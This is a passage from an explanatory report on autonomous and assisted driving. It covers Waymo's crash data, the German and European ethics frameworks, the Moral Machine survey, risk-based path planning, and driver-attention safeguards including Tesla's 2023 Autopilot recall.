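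Waymo did this analysis itself. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with American regulators and those of human drivers from police records, and counts them regardless of fault. It adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this assumption, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

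Waymo has also published a breakdown of injury crashes over its first 220.6 million miles, to March 2026:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | −84% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 139 | 73 | −48% |

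The average improves without a higher risk for any of these groups. Pedestrians gain more than motorcyclists, but both gain a great deal. The figures do not show whether children or disabled people benefit as much as other pedestrians.

The main independent check is an IIHS study from July 2026, which covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as in its own analysis, but the study's data end too early to confirm the latest figures. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later count for Austin shows 79 per cent fewer injury crashes, but that is a different measure over a longer period.

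Both comparisons use ordinary human drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted and those in old cars. That suits the German test, which is about replacing the driving people do now. The comparisons do not show whether Waymo meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive or how often they crash. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the results mainly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven ones, which answers this objection better than collecting more miles to compare with average human driving.

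The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city. Up to March 2026, Waymo had 0.70 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 7.25 for human drivers, a reduction of 90 per cent. In Los Angeles it had 0.91, compared with 2.42 for human drivers, a reduction of 62 per cent. Waymo's advantage might be even smaller in places where people already drive safely. The cities in the comparison get hardly any snow, and the figures leave out motorways. Waymo also could not match its own driving with human driving by time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

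The evidence on Waymo's safety is weakest for deaths. The company groups them with serious injuries, and Clubic notes that Waymo has not driven enough miles to analyse them separately. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million mile threshold, but that threshold assumes a fleet with no deaths and uses a national death rate that does not fit city streets. Past mileage also cannot be used to predict very rare disasters, such as an attack on a whole fleet.

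Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months in the federal records, a figure that includes any physical contact. By Waymo's estimate, about 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. The safety researcher Phil Koopman objects that summary figures can serve as publicity and obscure unusual failures. Regulators need to know about these failures too, because a fault that has injured one person may be present in every car. David Harkey of IIHS, whose institute found the lower crash rates, says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

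### Harm that the figures miss

Waymo's figures already include some of the harm from changed behaviour, because they count crashes in which a driver follows a robotaxi too closely and runs into it. Rear-end collisions fell least of the crash types in the table, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. As with California's crash records, a high share does not prove that the drivers behind were careless. Waymo also had only about half as many of these crashes as human drivers, so any extra carelessness has not cancelled out the benefit.

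Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. The company may have to report such a crash to the regulator if its car seems to have contributed, but excludes it from the comparison because police data do not list human-driven cars that avoided contact either. This treats both sides alike, but it means that if a motorist swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count toward Waymo's rate.

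The same is true of a pedestrian who gets used to cars that always stop for her and then steps out in front of a human driver. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, so her injury could even raise the human crash rate and make the robotaxis look slightly better. Robotaxis may also prevent crashes that are not credited to them, for example by keeping to the speed limit and slowing down the drivers behind them.

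The German test and the second British aim concern all harm on the roads, so the automated cars' own crash rate is not enough to show whether a fleet meets them. Researchers would have to count injuries to everyone in a district before and after robotaxis arrive, and compare the change with the change in similar districts without robotaxis. With about 4,000 Waymos spread over 15 cities, the effect may be too small to detect. It will be easier to measure once there are more robotaxis, but by then many more people will have been exposed to any harm they cause.

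## What do ethical frameworks ask of the car's design?

Under ethical frameworks, cars should prevent crashes and should not choose victims based on who those people are. The frameworks differ on how a car should distribute the risk it cannot remove. The two most comprehensive official documents are the 20 rules Germany's Ethics Commission issued in 2017 and the 20 recommendations an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2020. The German rules limit what a car may do to any one person in an emergency, while the European group would judge a car mainly by how it distributes risk in ordinary driving.

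### The German rules

Germany's transport minister appointed the commission in July 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14 members. They included a Catholic bishop, the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, whose products the rules would affect. One member, Luetge, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that few if any countries had drawn up a broad ethics code for such cars before regulating them.

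The rules are based on human dignity, which the German constitution protects in its first article. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The Ethics Commission applied the same reasoning to cars.

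If a crash is unavoidable, the commission says the software must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. It knew that following this rule could cause other harm, such as an oil spill from a tanker lorry or injuries after property damage cuts off a city's electricity. But it kept the rule because engineers can program it now and it gives the right answer in most cases.

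The commission did not think anyone could write a general rule for choosing between one person's life and another's. It gave the example of a car on a hillside road that comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to drive off the cliff to save them. In an automated car, a programmer would have made that choice for him in advance, without knowing the situation. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not to blame. The court makes that judgement afterwards, from the details of the case, and the commission saw no way to turn it into code.

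Rule 9 contains the strictest limits. The car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition, and it must not offset victims against one another, for example by killing one person to save two. People who help create the risk must not sacrifice people who don't. A car therefore must not swerve onto the pavement to save its occupants, though the commission also refuses to make occupants give up their lives for others.

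Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission distinguishes this from offsetting by when the choice is made. Before anyone knows who the victims will be, such programming can lower the risk to every road user equally, which the commission compares to vaccination. Once particular people are in danger, nobody may sacrifice one of them to save others.

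But programmers write the software before anyone knows who the victims will be. If everyone is equally likely to be any of the six people, a rule to swerve towards the one lowers everyone's risk in advance. The vaccination argument therefore seems to justify the trade that the commission wanted to forbid. When several people are already in danger and the only question is how many will survive, the report suggests that saving the most may be reasonable, but the commission's members did not fully agree, and the report asks for further study.

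### The European recommendations

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) is a report by 14 experts in ethics, law, philosophy and automated driving. It bases its recommendations on eight principles drawn from the European Union's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, including dignity, justice and the duty not to harm. Six of the recommendations are about safety, nine are about data and algorithms, and five are about responsibility.

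| | German rules | European recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for allowing the cars | Less harm overall than human drivers cause | No more harm to any category of road user, for each new model or update |
| Unavoidable crashes | People before property, no choice by personal features, no offsetting | Acceptable if the car managed risk properly beforehand |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | As little risk to them as possible | Extra protection, to reduce existing inequalities |
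| Driving data | Owners and users decide whether to pass it on | Explicit consent for data the car doesn't need, and no refusal of service to those who decline |
| Learning from crashes | An independent public agency should process the lessons | Investigators and researchers should have access to the data |

Under both frameworks, prevention comes first, the public should know how the cars work, and someone other than the manufacturer should study what goes wrong. Tesla sends full crash reports to the regulator but hides details from everyone else. This would satisfy only part of the European recommendation, since researchers could not use those details.

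The European safety condition is much stricter than the German one. In the invented city where automated cars cut total deaths by a quarter but killed more pedestrians, the cars would pass the German test and fail the European one. The European group also rejects any trade-off between injuries and benefits such as cleaner air or less congestion. Britain's draft principle falls between the two, because it forbids only a "disproportionate" increase in one group's risk.

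Bonnefon and colleagues also want automated cars to correct inequalities that human drivers have created. If cyclists' share of road deaths exceeds their share of time on the road, and cars are involved in many of those deaths, regulators could require automated cars to slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if other road users get less. The group would allow this only if the cars can recognise cyclists reliably and the change does not raise the harm to any other category of road user above its present level.

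The group treats unavoidable crashes as the extreme end of the same task. It doubts that anyone could identify the exact moment when ordinary risk management becomes a choice between victims. It would therefore accept what a car does in such a crash if the car had followed the principles for distributing risk all along and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation.

This avoids writing a list of whom to save, but the car may still favour some people over others. The European group suggests extra caution around young children because their movements are hard to predict. Giving children more room seems harmless in ordinary traffic, but in the last second before a crash the same software might steer away from a child and towards an adult, although rule 9 forbids distinctions by age. A programmer could comply with both documents by basing the extra room on how unpredictably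 a person moves, regardless of age, but the cars would still protect children more often.

### What has become law

Germany turned part of the code into law in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, proposed moving driverless cars from trials to regular operation. Section 1e, which the resulting act added to the Road Traffic Act, requires the cars to have a system for avoiding accidents. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. An ordinance from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), governs how the cars obtain approval and operate in defined areas.

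European Union rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles contain the same ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. They also forbid a car to put its occupants' lives above those of people outside it. Both laws contain the bans people agree on most easily. Neither specifies whether a car may count victims, or how much extra risk it may put on one person to protect another, so the manufacturer still has to settle those questions in its software.

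### Forty million answers

One way to fill any gaps in the law is to ask the public. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, built a website that showed visitors an automated car about to kill someone, for instance because its brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether the car stayed on course or swerved, and each choice killed a different group of one to five characters.

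Each session on the site had 13 scenarios. One was random, and the other 12 included two for each of six comparisons: more lives against fewer, humans against pets, young against old, women against men, fit against less fit, and high social status against low. The site also varied whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving a group required the car to swerve. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor mattered while the others varied. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

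The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, or about three times in four when the choice was directly between the two. A car that followed the majority would therefore go against the preference of a substantial minority. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. About 490,000 visitors answered questions about themselves, and no group by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences.

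Countries differed more. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, Awad and colleagues found three clusters:

| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Stronger preference for saving the greater number |
| Eastern | Japan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
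| Southern | Latin America, France | Stronger preference for women, the young and the fit, weaker for humans over pets |

The description of the Western cluster comes from *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. Some differences correlated with social conditions. People in more economically unequal countries more strongly favoured high-status characters. People in countries that were richer or had stronger legal institutions were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

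### Should programmers use the answers?

Public opinion supports rule 7 of the German code, which puts people before animals. It conflicts with rule 9, which forbids using age to choose whom to spare, because most participants would do so. Awad and colleagues don't conclude that rule 9 is wrong, but they argue that a government that refuses to favour children must be ready to explain why, and to face the anger when a car kills one. They also argue that a solution ethicists agreed on would be useless if people rejected it and refused to travel in the cars, and that the rarity of such crashes doesn't justify leaving the matter open.

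It is technically possible to go further and build the survey answers into a car. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* treats the survey data as a first step towards a model that rates how bad each outcome is relative to the others. Other researchers want a more limited role for surveys. According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, surveys can reveal where people's intuitions conflict with regulation and supply starting values for formal models, but they are not a blueprint for cars. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* proposes testing public attitudes against ethical theories and adjusting both, so that a prejudice would not become policy just because it is common.

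Designers have good reasons not to take the weights directly from the survey. Participants knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, whereas a real car has to estimate whether a shape is a child, whether a collision will happen and how bad it will be. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty is technologically unrealistic and that their participants, who chose to take part, may not be representative of their countries.

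The format also forced people to choose, because they could not ask the car to treat everyone alike. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a 2020 study, most people took it, which suggests that many of the Moral Machine's participants ranked people only because they had to. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, even when that did not produce the best result. People cannot easily express this preference for a predictable car in a survey that only lets them choose between two groups of victims.

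Even an accurate survey would record only what people prefer, and their preferences may be unjust. The link between economic inequality and favouring the rich suggests that some answers repeat an injustice that people are used to. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* sorted the answers of 51,122 participants by ethical theory, and left out social status, gender and fitness because the theories it used do not distinguish people on those grounds.

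Moral opinions also differ by region. The survey places Spain in the Western cluster and France in the Southern one, so a car that followed local opinion would change its priorities when it crossed the border between them. *The Relativistic Car* explains that if moral truth depends on a culture's beliefs, the same swerve could be right for people in one country and wrong for those in another. If it doesn't, at least one country is mistaken, and the survey can't show which.

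Local preferences may not be deep or lasting, either. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians in Japan than in Britain. The paper suggests that the difference may be due to communal values or to recent Japanese news about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians. A carmaker can use such surveys to predict which crashes will cause outrage, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular choice of victim is right.

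### Planning a path by risk

A car also makes choices about other people's safety in normal driving, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned the European group's approach into software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Geisslinger and others, including Luetge of the German commission, had argued in an earlier paper that cars should follow an "ethics of risk" and presented a first version of the formula.

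The software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path and each road user, it estimates the probability of a collision and rates the harm the collision would do from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two to get the risk at each moment, and uses the highest value along the path. The harm estimate depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact, the part of the vehicle hit, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age, gender and other personal characteristics.

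The software then sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, unless no other path is available. Among the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost, which combines risk with travel time and comfort. If every path is too dangerous, only risk counts. The cost of risk is

*J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R*

Here *J_B* is the average risk to all road users, *J_E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, and *J_M* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer. *J_R* reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger. The weights *w* determine how much each term matters.

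An invented example shows how the terms can conflict. A car passing a cyclist can either stay close to her or move towards oncoming traffic. The numbers are units of expected harm, and the example applies the worst-off term to them.

| | Stay close | Move over |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 8 | 3 |
| Car's occupants | 1 | 2 |
| Oncoming traffic | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 11 |
| Average, *J_B* | 3.33 | 3.67 |
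| Average difference, *J_E* | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Worst-off party, *J_M* | 8 | 6 |

A car that minimises the total stays close, because the total is 10 there and 11 if it moves over. Protecting the worst-off party favours moving over, which reduces the worst-off party's figure from 8 to 6, and the equality term favours it too. With all three weights set to 1, moving over has the lower combined score, about 12.3 compared with 16. The car would stay close only if the weight on the average were more than six times the other two weights combined.

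The actual *J_M* term uses the size of the possible harm and ignores its probability, which can reverse the answer. If moving over carries a tiny chance of a head-on crash with harm 1, and staying close makes a collision with harm 0.8 quite likely, the term favours staying close. Geisslinger and colleagues raise the harm to a power of 1 or more. A power above 1 shrinks harms below 1 and so reduces the term's influence, but the term still does not distinguish a remote danger from a likely one.

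Responsibility can also change the result. Geisslinger and colleagues assign a small share of it to every motorist because heavy, fast vehicles make the road more dangerous. If the software therefore discounts the risk to people in cars by a fifth, staying close totals 9.6 and moving over 9.4, so even choosing the lowest total now means moving over. If it instead discounts only the cyclist's risk, by half, because she has broken a traffic rule, staying close totals 6 and moving over 9.5, so the car stays close.

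These figures assume that the software averages *J_R* over the road users, as it does with *J_B*. The published formula for *J_R* doesn't divide by the number of road users. If the car followed that formula with three road users, it could lower *J_R* by increasing the danger to anyone with more than a third of the responsibility. The omission is surely an oversight, since Geisslinger and colleagues say the car should never try to endanger such people without any benefit, but it shows how a small mathematical error could reverse an ethical principle.

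They hope that the responsibility term will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars that always stop. But the danger this term creates, like that of a very rare failure to brake, is too small for pedestrians to notice. The software would also have to assign blame using sensor data, and it cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility term. They compared it with a standard planner that ignored risk and a selfish one that considered only the risk to its own car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less danger than the selfish one did, and its own occupants to about as much. But in the crashes that occurred, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under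 both planners. There were few crashes, and the simulated road users did not react to the car. The results suggest the approach is feasible, but do not show that it would prevent injuries on real streets.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from the car's point of view and minimising it from the point of view of other road users.

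### Who sets the weights?

The weights matter because a manufacturer could use them to shift risk. Buyers have reason to prefer a car that protects them whatever the danger to others, so a company could win sales by giving its customers' safety more weight than everyone else's. A cyclist would bear the extra risk without ever seeing the setting. The moral hazard is the same as with the omitted sensor, except that the manufacturer saves nothing on parts. The shift in risk would also be very hard to detect, since an outsider would need to observe a great many near misses to notice that one make of car passes cyclists a few centimetres closer than another.

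People may be less selfish about small risks than about certain death. In a survey by Krügel and Uhl on how automated cars should divide risk in traffic, participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Their answers had no consequences for them, though, and a buyer comparing two cars might choose differently.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights for society to agree on and allow them to vary between countries and perhaps individuals. Individual settings would be a mistake if they let an owner move risk from herself to strangers. A common setting that manufacturers must publish would be safer, and it would fit the German demand that an independent body review how the cars are programmed.

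### Three moral theories and one cyclist

Philosophers would disagree about how to choose the weights. A consequentialist judges an action by its results. If every unit of expected harm counts equally, she has the car stay close to the cyclist, because that gives the lowest total. But she still has to decide which results count. If close passes frighten people into giving up cycling, the harm goes beyond this one encounter, and even a little of that wider harm would outweigh a difference of one unit. The car's estimates are also probably too inaccurate for that difference to be meaningful.

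Duty-based ethics, often associated with Immanuel Kant, limits what we may do to a person even when the total would improve. On one reading, the car should not move over, because that would endanger oncoming drivers to reduce the cyclist's risk. On another, passing her so closely already wrongs her, since she is in danger only because the car is overtaking. The German rule against sacrificing uninvolved people doesn't resolve this, because the cyclist and the oncoming drivers are all taking part in traffic. The theory also needs a limit on how much risk anyone may impose, since forbidding all risk would rule out driving.

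A contractualist looks for a rule that nobody could reasonably reject. If she compares the strongest complaint on each side, she has the car move over, because the cyclist faces 8 while people in oncoming traffic face 6. The case for moving over is stronger if several people share that 6, since three people sharing it equally would face only 2 each.

A contractualist might instead ask people to choose a rule before they know whether they will be cycling or driving. They could then accept the rule that leads to the least total harm, since it gives each of them the best chance of avoiding harm over a lifetime. But someone who cycles every day and has no car would have good reason to refuse. Contractualism's answer therefore depends on when people make the agreement and how much they know about themselves.

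The European recommendations favour giving the cyclist more room, but only if the harm to other road users stays at or below its present level. The numbers in the example are therefore not enough to decide the case. The car may move over if human drivers already impose 7 units on oncoming traffic in this situation, but not if they impose 2.

Under all of these views, the car should usually slow down and stay behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear, an option the example leaves out. The planner can do this, because the car waits if overtaking exceeds the maximum acceptable risk and waiting does not. But waiting makes trips longer, so a manufacturer that advertises quick journeys has a reason to set that maximum high. This trade-off between a passenger's time and a small danger to a cyclist is less dramatic than choosing whom to kill when the brakes fail, but an automated car faces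 it on nearly every trip through a city.

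## What design keeps a driver from relying on the car too much?

A driver-assistance system can check whether the driver is watching the road, warn her when she isn't, and slow the car if she ignores the warning. It can also be designed to work only on suitable roads, or to let her steer while it is on. None of the 14 systems in the main American ratings did all of this well. In December 2023, Tesla sent a software update to about two million cars to fix Autopilot's safeguards against inattention, but regulators soon doubted that it had worked. Good design can make inattention rarer and less dangerous, but the driver must still pay attention unless the car can drive without supervision.

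### What the ethical rules require

Bonnefon and colleagues assume people will misuse automated driving systems, some deliberately and some without noticing. They want manufacturers to prevent unsafe use "by inherently safe design", planning for inattention, fatigue and misuse from the start. They would hold a driver responsible for obvious misuse only to the extent that she had a fair opportunity to use the car safely.

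The rules of Germany's Ethics Commission are more specific about takeovers. Under rule 16, it must be clear at every moment whether the human or the system is responsible for control, and the car should record each takeover. Rule 17 requires designs that make abrupt takeovers virtually unnecessary. Under rule 19, the car must reach a safe condition in an emergency without human help.

The commission was thinking mainly of Levels 4 and 5. A Level 2 system can't fully satisfy rule 17, because it relies on the driver to catch what it misses, often at short notice. One could conclude that carmakers shouldn't sell such systems. A milder reading, closer to the European recommendation, is that the design should make abrupt takeovers rare and let the car stop safely if the driver doesn't respond.

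In a simulator study cited by Bonnefon and colleagues, drivers had two seconds to take over when the system failed just before a curve, and none of them kept the car on the road. In other simulator studies, professional lorry drivers in electronically linked convoys responded well to timely requests to take over in non-critical situations. They also had to signal that they were ready before they took over.

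### Why a warning is not enough

Tesla says Autopilot is for a fully attentive driver with her hands on the wheel (Insurance Journal, 2024). A dashboard message or user agreement can make that requirement clear and may affect who pays after a crash, but it doesn't make it easier to monitor the car for an hour.

The warnings were not enough to prevent many crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports on 956 crashes up to August 2023 and identifies 467 that fit three patterns, at least 13 of them fatal. In the largest group, 211 crashes, a Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to respond.

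NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in the 109 of these crashes where investigators could determine it. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19. In 82 per cent of the crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had nevertheless satisfied Autopilot's attention checks.

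NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and inspired confidence but had weak checks on the driver, and that this combination led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Crash files leave out trips where a warning worked, so they can't show how many crashes the warnings prevented. But if a manufacturer can foresee misuse, telling drivers not to misuse the system isn't enough to meet the European recommendation.

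### How the safeguards scored

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Of 14 systems from nine carmakers, only Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). General Motors' Super Cruise and one Nissan system were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor.

| Safeguard | What IIHS requires | Systems rated good, out of 14 |
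|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | The car detects when the driver's eyes are off the road or her hands are not ready | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or slowing before 20 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Slowing within 35 seconds, a call for help, and no restart on that trip | 1 |
| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms each one | 12 |
| Moving off after a stop | Automatic only after a short stop and if the driver is watching | 7 |
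| Shared steering | The system stays on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 |
| Other safety features | Seat belts, emergency braking and lane departure prevention must be in use | 3 |

For every safeguard except driver monitoring, at least one system earned a good rating. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the fixes were readily available, in some cases through a simple software update.

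He expected rapid improvement, but in January 2026 IIHS's ratings table still covered only these 14 systems, in cars no newer than the 2024 model year. The scores may be out of date. The institute's best-known award also gives carmakers little reason to improve their safeguards, because the criteria don't include them. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists crash protection, headlights and the ability to avoid collisions. Tesla's Model Y won the award in September 2026. The car may well deserve it on those criteria, but a buyer could easily assume that the award covers driver assistance too.

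### Watching hands and eyes

A steering-wheel sensor raises few privacy concerns because it needs no camera, but it measured attention poorly in the month-long Tesla trial. The NTSB has listed such indirect measures of a driver's engagement among the safety issues in a crash involving Autopilot.

A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes comes closer to measuring attention. In the IIHS tests, two Ford systems came closest to meeting the monitoring requirements. They alerted the driver immediately when the camera could not see her face, but did not detect when her hands were busy with something else.

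One of the two was BlueCruise, the system involved in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. The track tests measured how quickly a car responds to a driver who stays disengaged, but the driver in San Antonio kept glancing back at the road. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles divided attention, which is probably more common than complete neglect.

Cameras are also not yet good at recognising drunk drivers, such as the one in Philadelphia. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that American law calls for impairment detection in all new cars by 2027. But NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that sensor-based systems were not ready for sale to the public.

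### Alerts and lockouts

Designers have to choose how soon a car interrupts a driver once it detects inattention. When an IIHS test driver deliberately looked away with both hands occupied, Lexus's Teammate gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven other systems had not combined two kinds of alert after 15 seconds.

At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 1,000 feet in ten seconds and two thirds of a mile in 35, so even a car that meets the IIHS limits can go a long way without the driver watching the road. In 90 of the 109 Autopilot crashes with timing data, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds before the crash. If the driver looked away just as the hazard came into view, an alert at the ten-second limit would have come after the impact. Earlier alerts would help, but they would also interrupt more drivers who had only checked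 a mirror.

A lockout gives the driver a reason to avoid triggering alerts, because she loses access to the system if she ignores them. Unlike liability for a crash, this penalty can influence a driver who wrongly believes that her car will never crash, as long as she believes that it will detect her inattention.

In the earlier invented example, the threat of losing automation for a week keeps the driver attentive only if a suspension follows more than about one in eight of her inattentive trips. With automation on, looking away saves her $1.10 a trip, since attention costs her $2 and reduces her expected losses by 90 cents. If she watches the road, her total cost is $2.10 a trip, compared with $3 when she drives by hand, so the system is worth 90 cents a trip to her. Losing it for a week of ten trips costs her $9, and a one-in-eight chance of that loss roughly equals the $1.10 she saves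 by looking away.

Slowing the car can also protect drivers a penalty wouldn't help, such as one who has fainted, as long as the car doesn't create a new danger by stopping in fast traffic.

### Where the system runs and who steers

Limits on where a system will run work even when the driver isn't paying attention. Tesla designed Autopilot's automatic steering for motorways without cross traffic, but drivers could use it elsewhere. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, was in a fatal crash with a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, the driver would have had to steer. NHTSA's investigators thought an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time.

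A manufacturer that limits the system to certain types of road loses sales if buyers want to use it on ordinary roads. A limit based on road type alone would also not prevent crashes caused by the weather. In 145 of the crashes that NHTSA examined, a Tesla on Autopilot left the road in slippery conditions. To prevent those, the system would also have to detect wet or icy surfaces and not run on them.

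Sharing control keeps the driver physically involved. In most cars that IIHS rated, the driver can adjust the steering within her lane without turning the system off. Autopilot resisted such adjustments and then switched off its automated steering, which can discourage people from touching the wheel.

It also created confusion about who was steering, which German rule 16 is supposed to prevent. NHTSA found 111 crashes in which the driver apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, while cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 crashes it studied closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

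Many drivers seem willing to do some of the driving. In the survey reported in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, more people preferred hands-on systems than hands-free ones, and respondents overwhelmingly wanted to start lane changes themselves. However, these preferences don't show that sharing the steering with the car keeps drivers alert on a long trip. Shared steering also takes away some of the comfort that carmakers are trying to sell.

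### Training drivers or replacing them

Under the German commission's rule 20, driving lessons and the driving test should both cover automated systems. Lessons can correct false beliefs about what a car can do, but drivers' attention will still be limited. The Volvo trial is weak evidence that what people learn matters, because its most distracted group differed from the others in more than its training. Lessons also reach mostly new drivers, and a software update may change the car after they pass their test.

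A manufacturer can keep drivers from relying on the car too much by removing the driver's role, as Waymo has done. But the car must then handle every emergency itself, including reaching a safe condition.

Stopping is not always safe. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because it tried to pull over, and the two Tesla drivers in Florida and Arizona died in cars that had stopped in motorway lanes open to traffic. The German commission wanted countries to agree on what counts as a safe condition. A useful definition would have to cover the traffic behind the car and anyone beside or underneath it.

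A carmaker could instead leave out continuous steering but keep emergency braking, which clearly prevents crashes. Drivers would lose a convenience, but probably little safety. Jessica Jermakian of IIHS told Motor1 in 2026 that the institute still saw no benefit from combining adaptive cruise control with automatic lane centring, and that people were more likely to be distracted while using the two together.

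### The recall of two million Teslas

Tesla's recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023 applied several of these ideas at once. NHTSA had opened its investigation of Autopilot after Teslas repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. In its filing, which NHTSA published, Tesla accepted that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, although it did not agree with the agency's analysis. It fixed the cars with a software update sent over a network.

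NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes:

| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that automatic steering is off | An optional setting cancels steering and cruise control together, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
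| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The changes still let drivers use Autopilot on ordinary roads. The suspension would also have affected few drivers in the month-long Tesla trial. Only one of the 14 had three or more lockouts, though the update may count lapses more strictly than the older software did.

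On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests as the main reasons for doubt. With the cabin camera obscured, testers found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. The setting that cancels steering and cruise control together was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after activation.

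NHTSA counted 20 crashes of the familiar types in cars that had the update, or between four and five a month, compared with about 17 a month in the year to August 2023. However, the later count was preliminary, and not every car had the update from the first day. A fair comparison would need the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide. The remedy didn't eliminate the problem, and these counts aren't enough to tell how much it helped.

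NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September 2024 to hand over some of the remaining documents, and it is unclear what the agency concluded. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, had the update by the end of 2025. A manufacturer can deliver a safeguard quickly through software but can weaken it just as quickly, so regulators need to check cars after the repair as well as before it.

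### Two United Nations regulations

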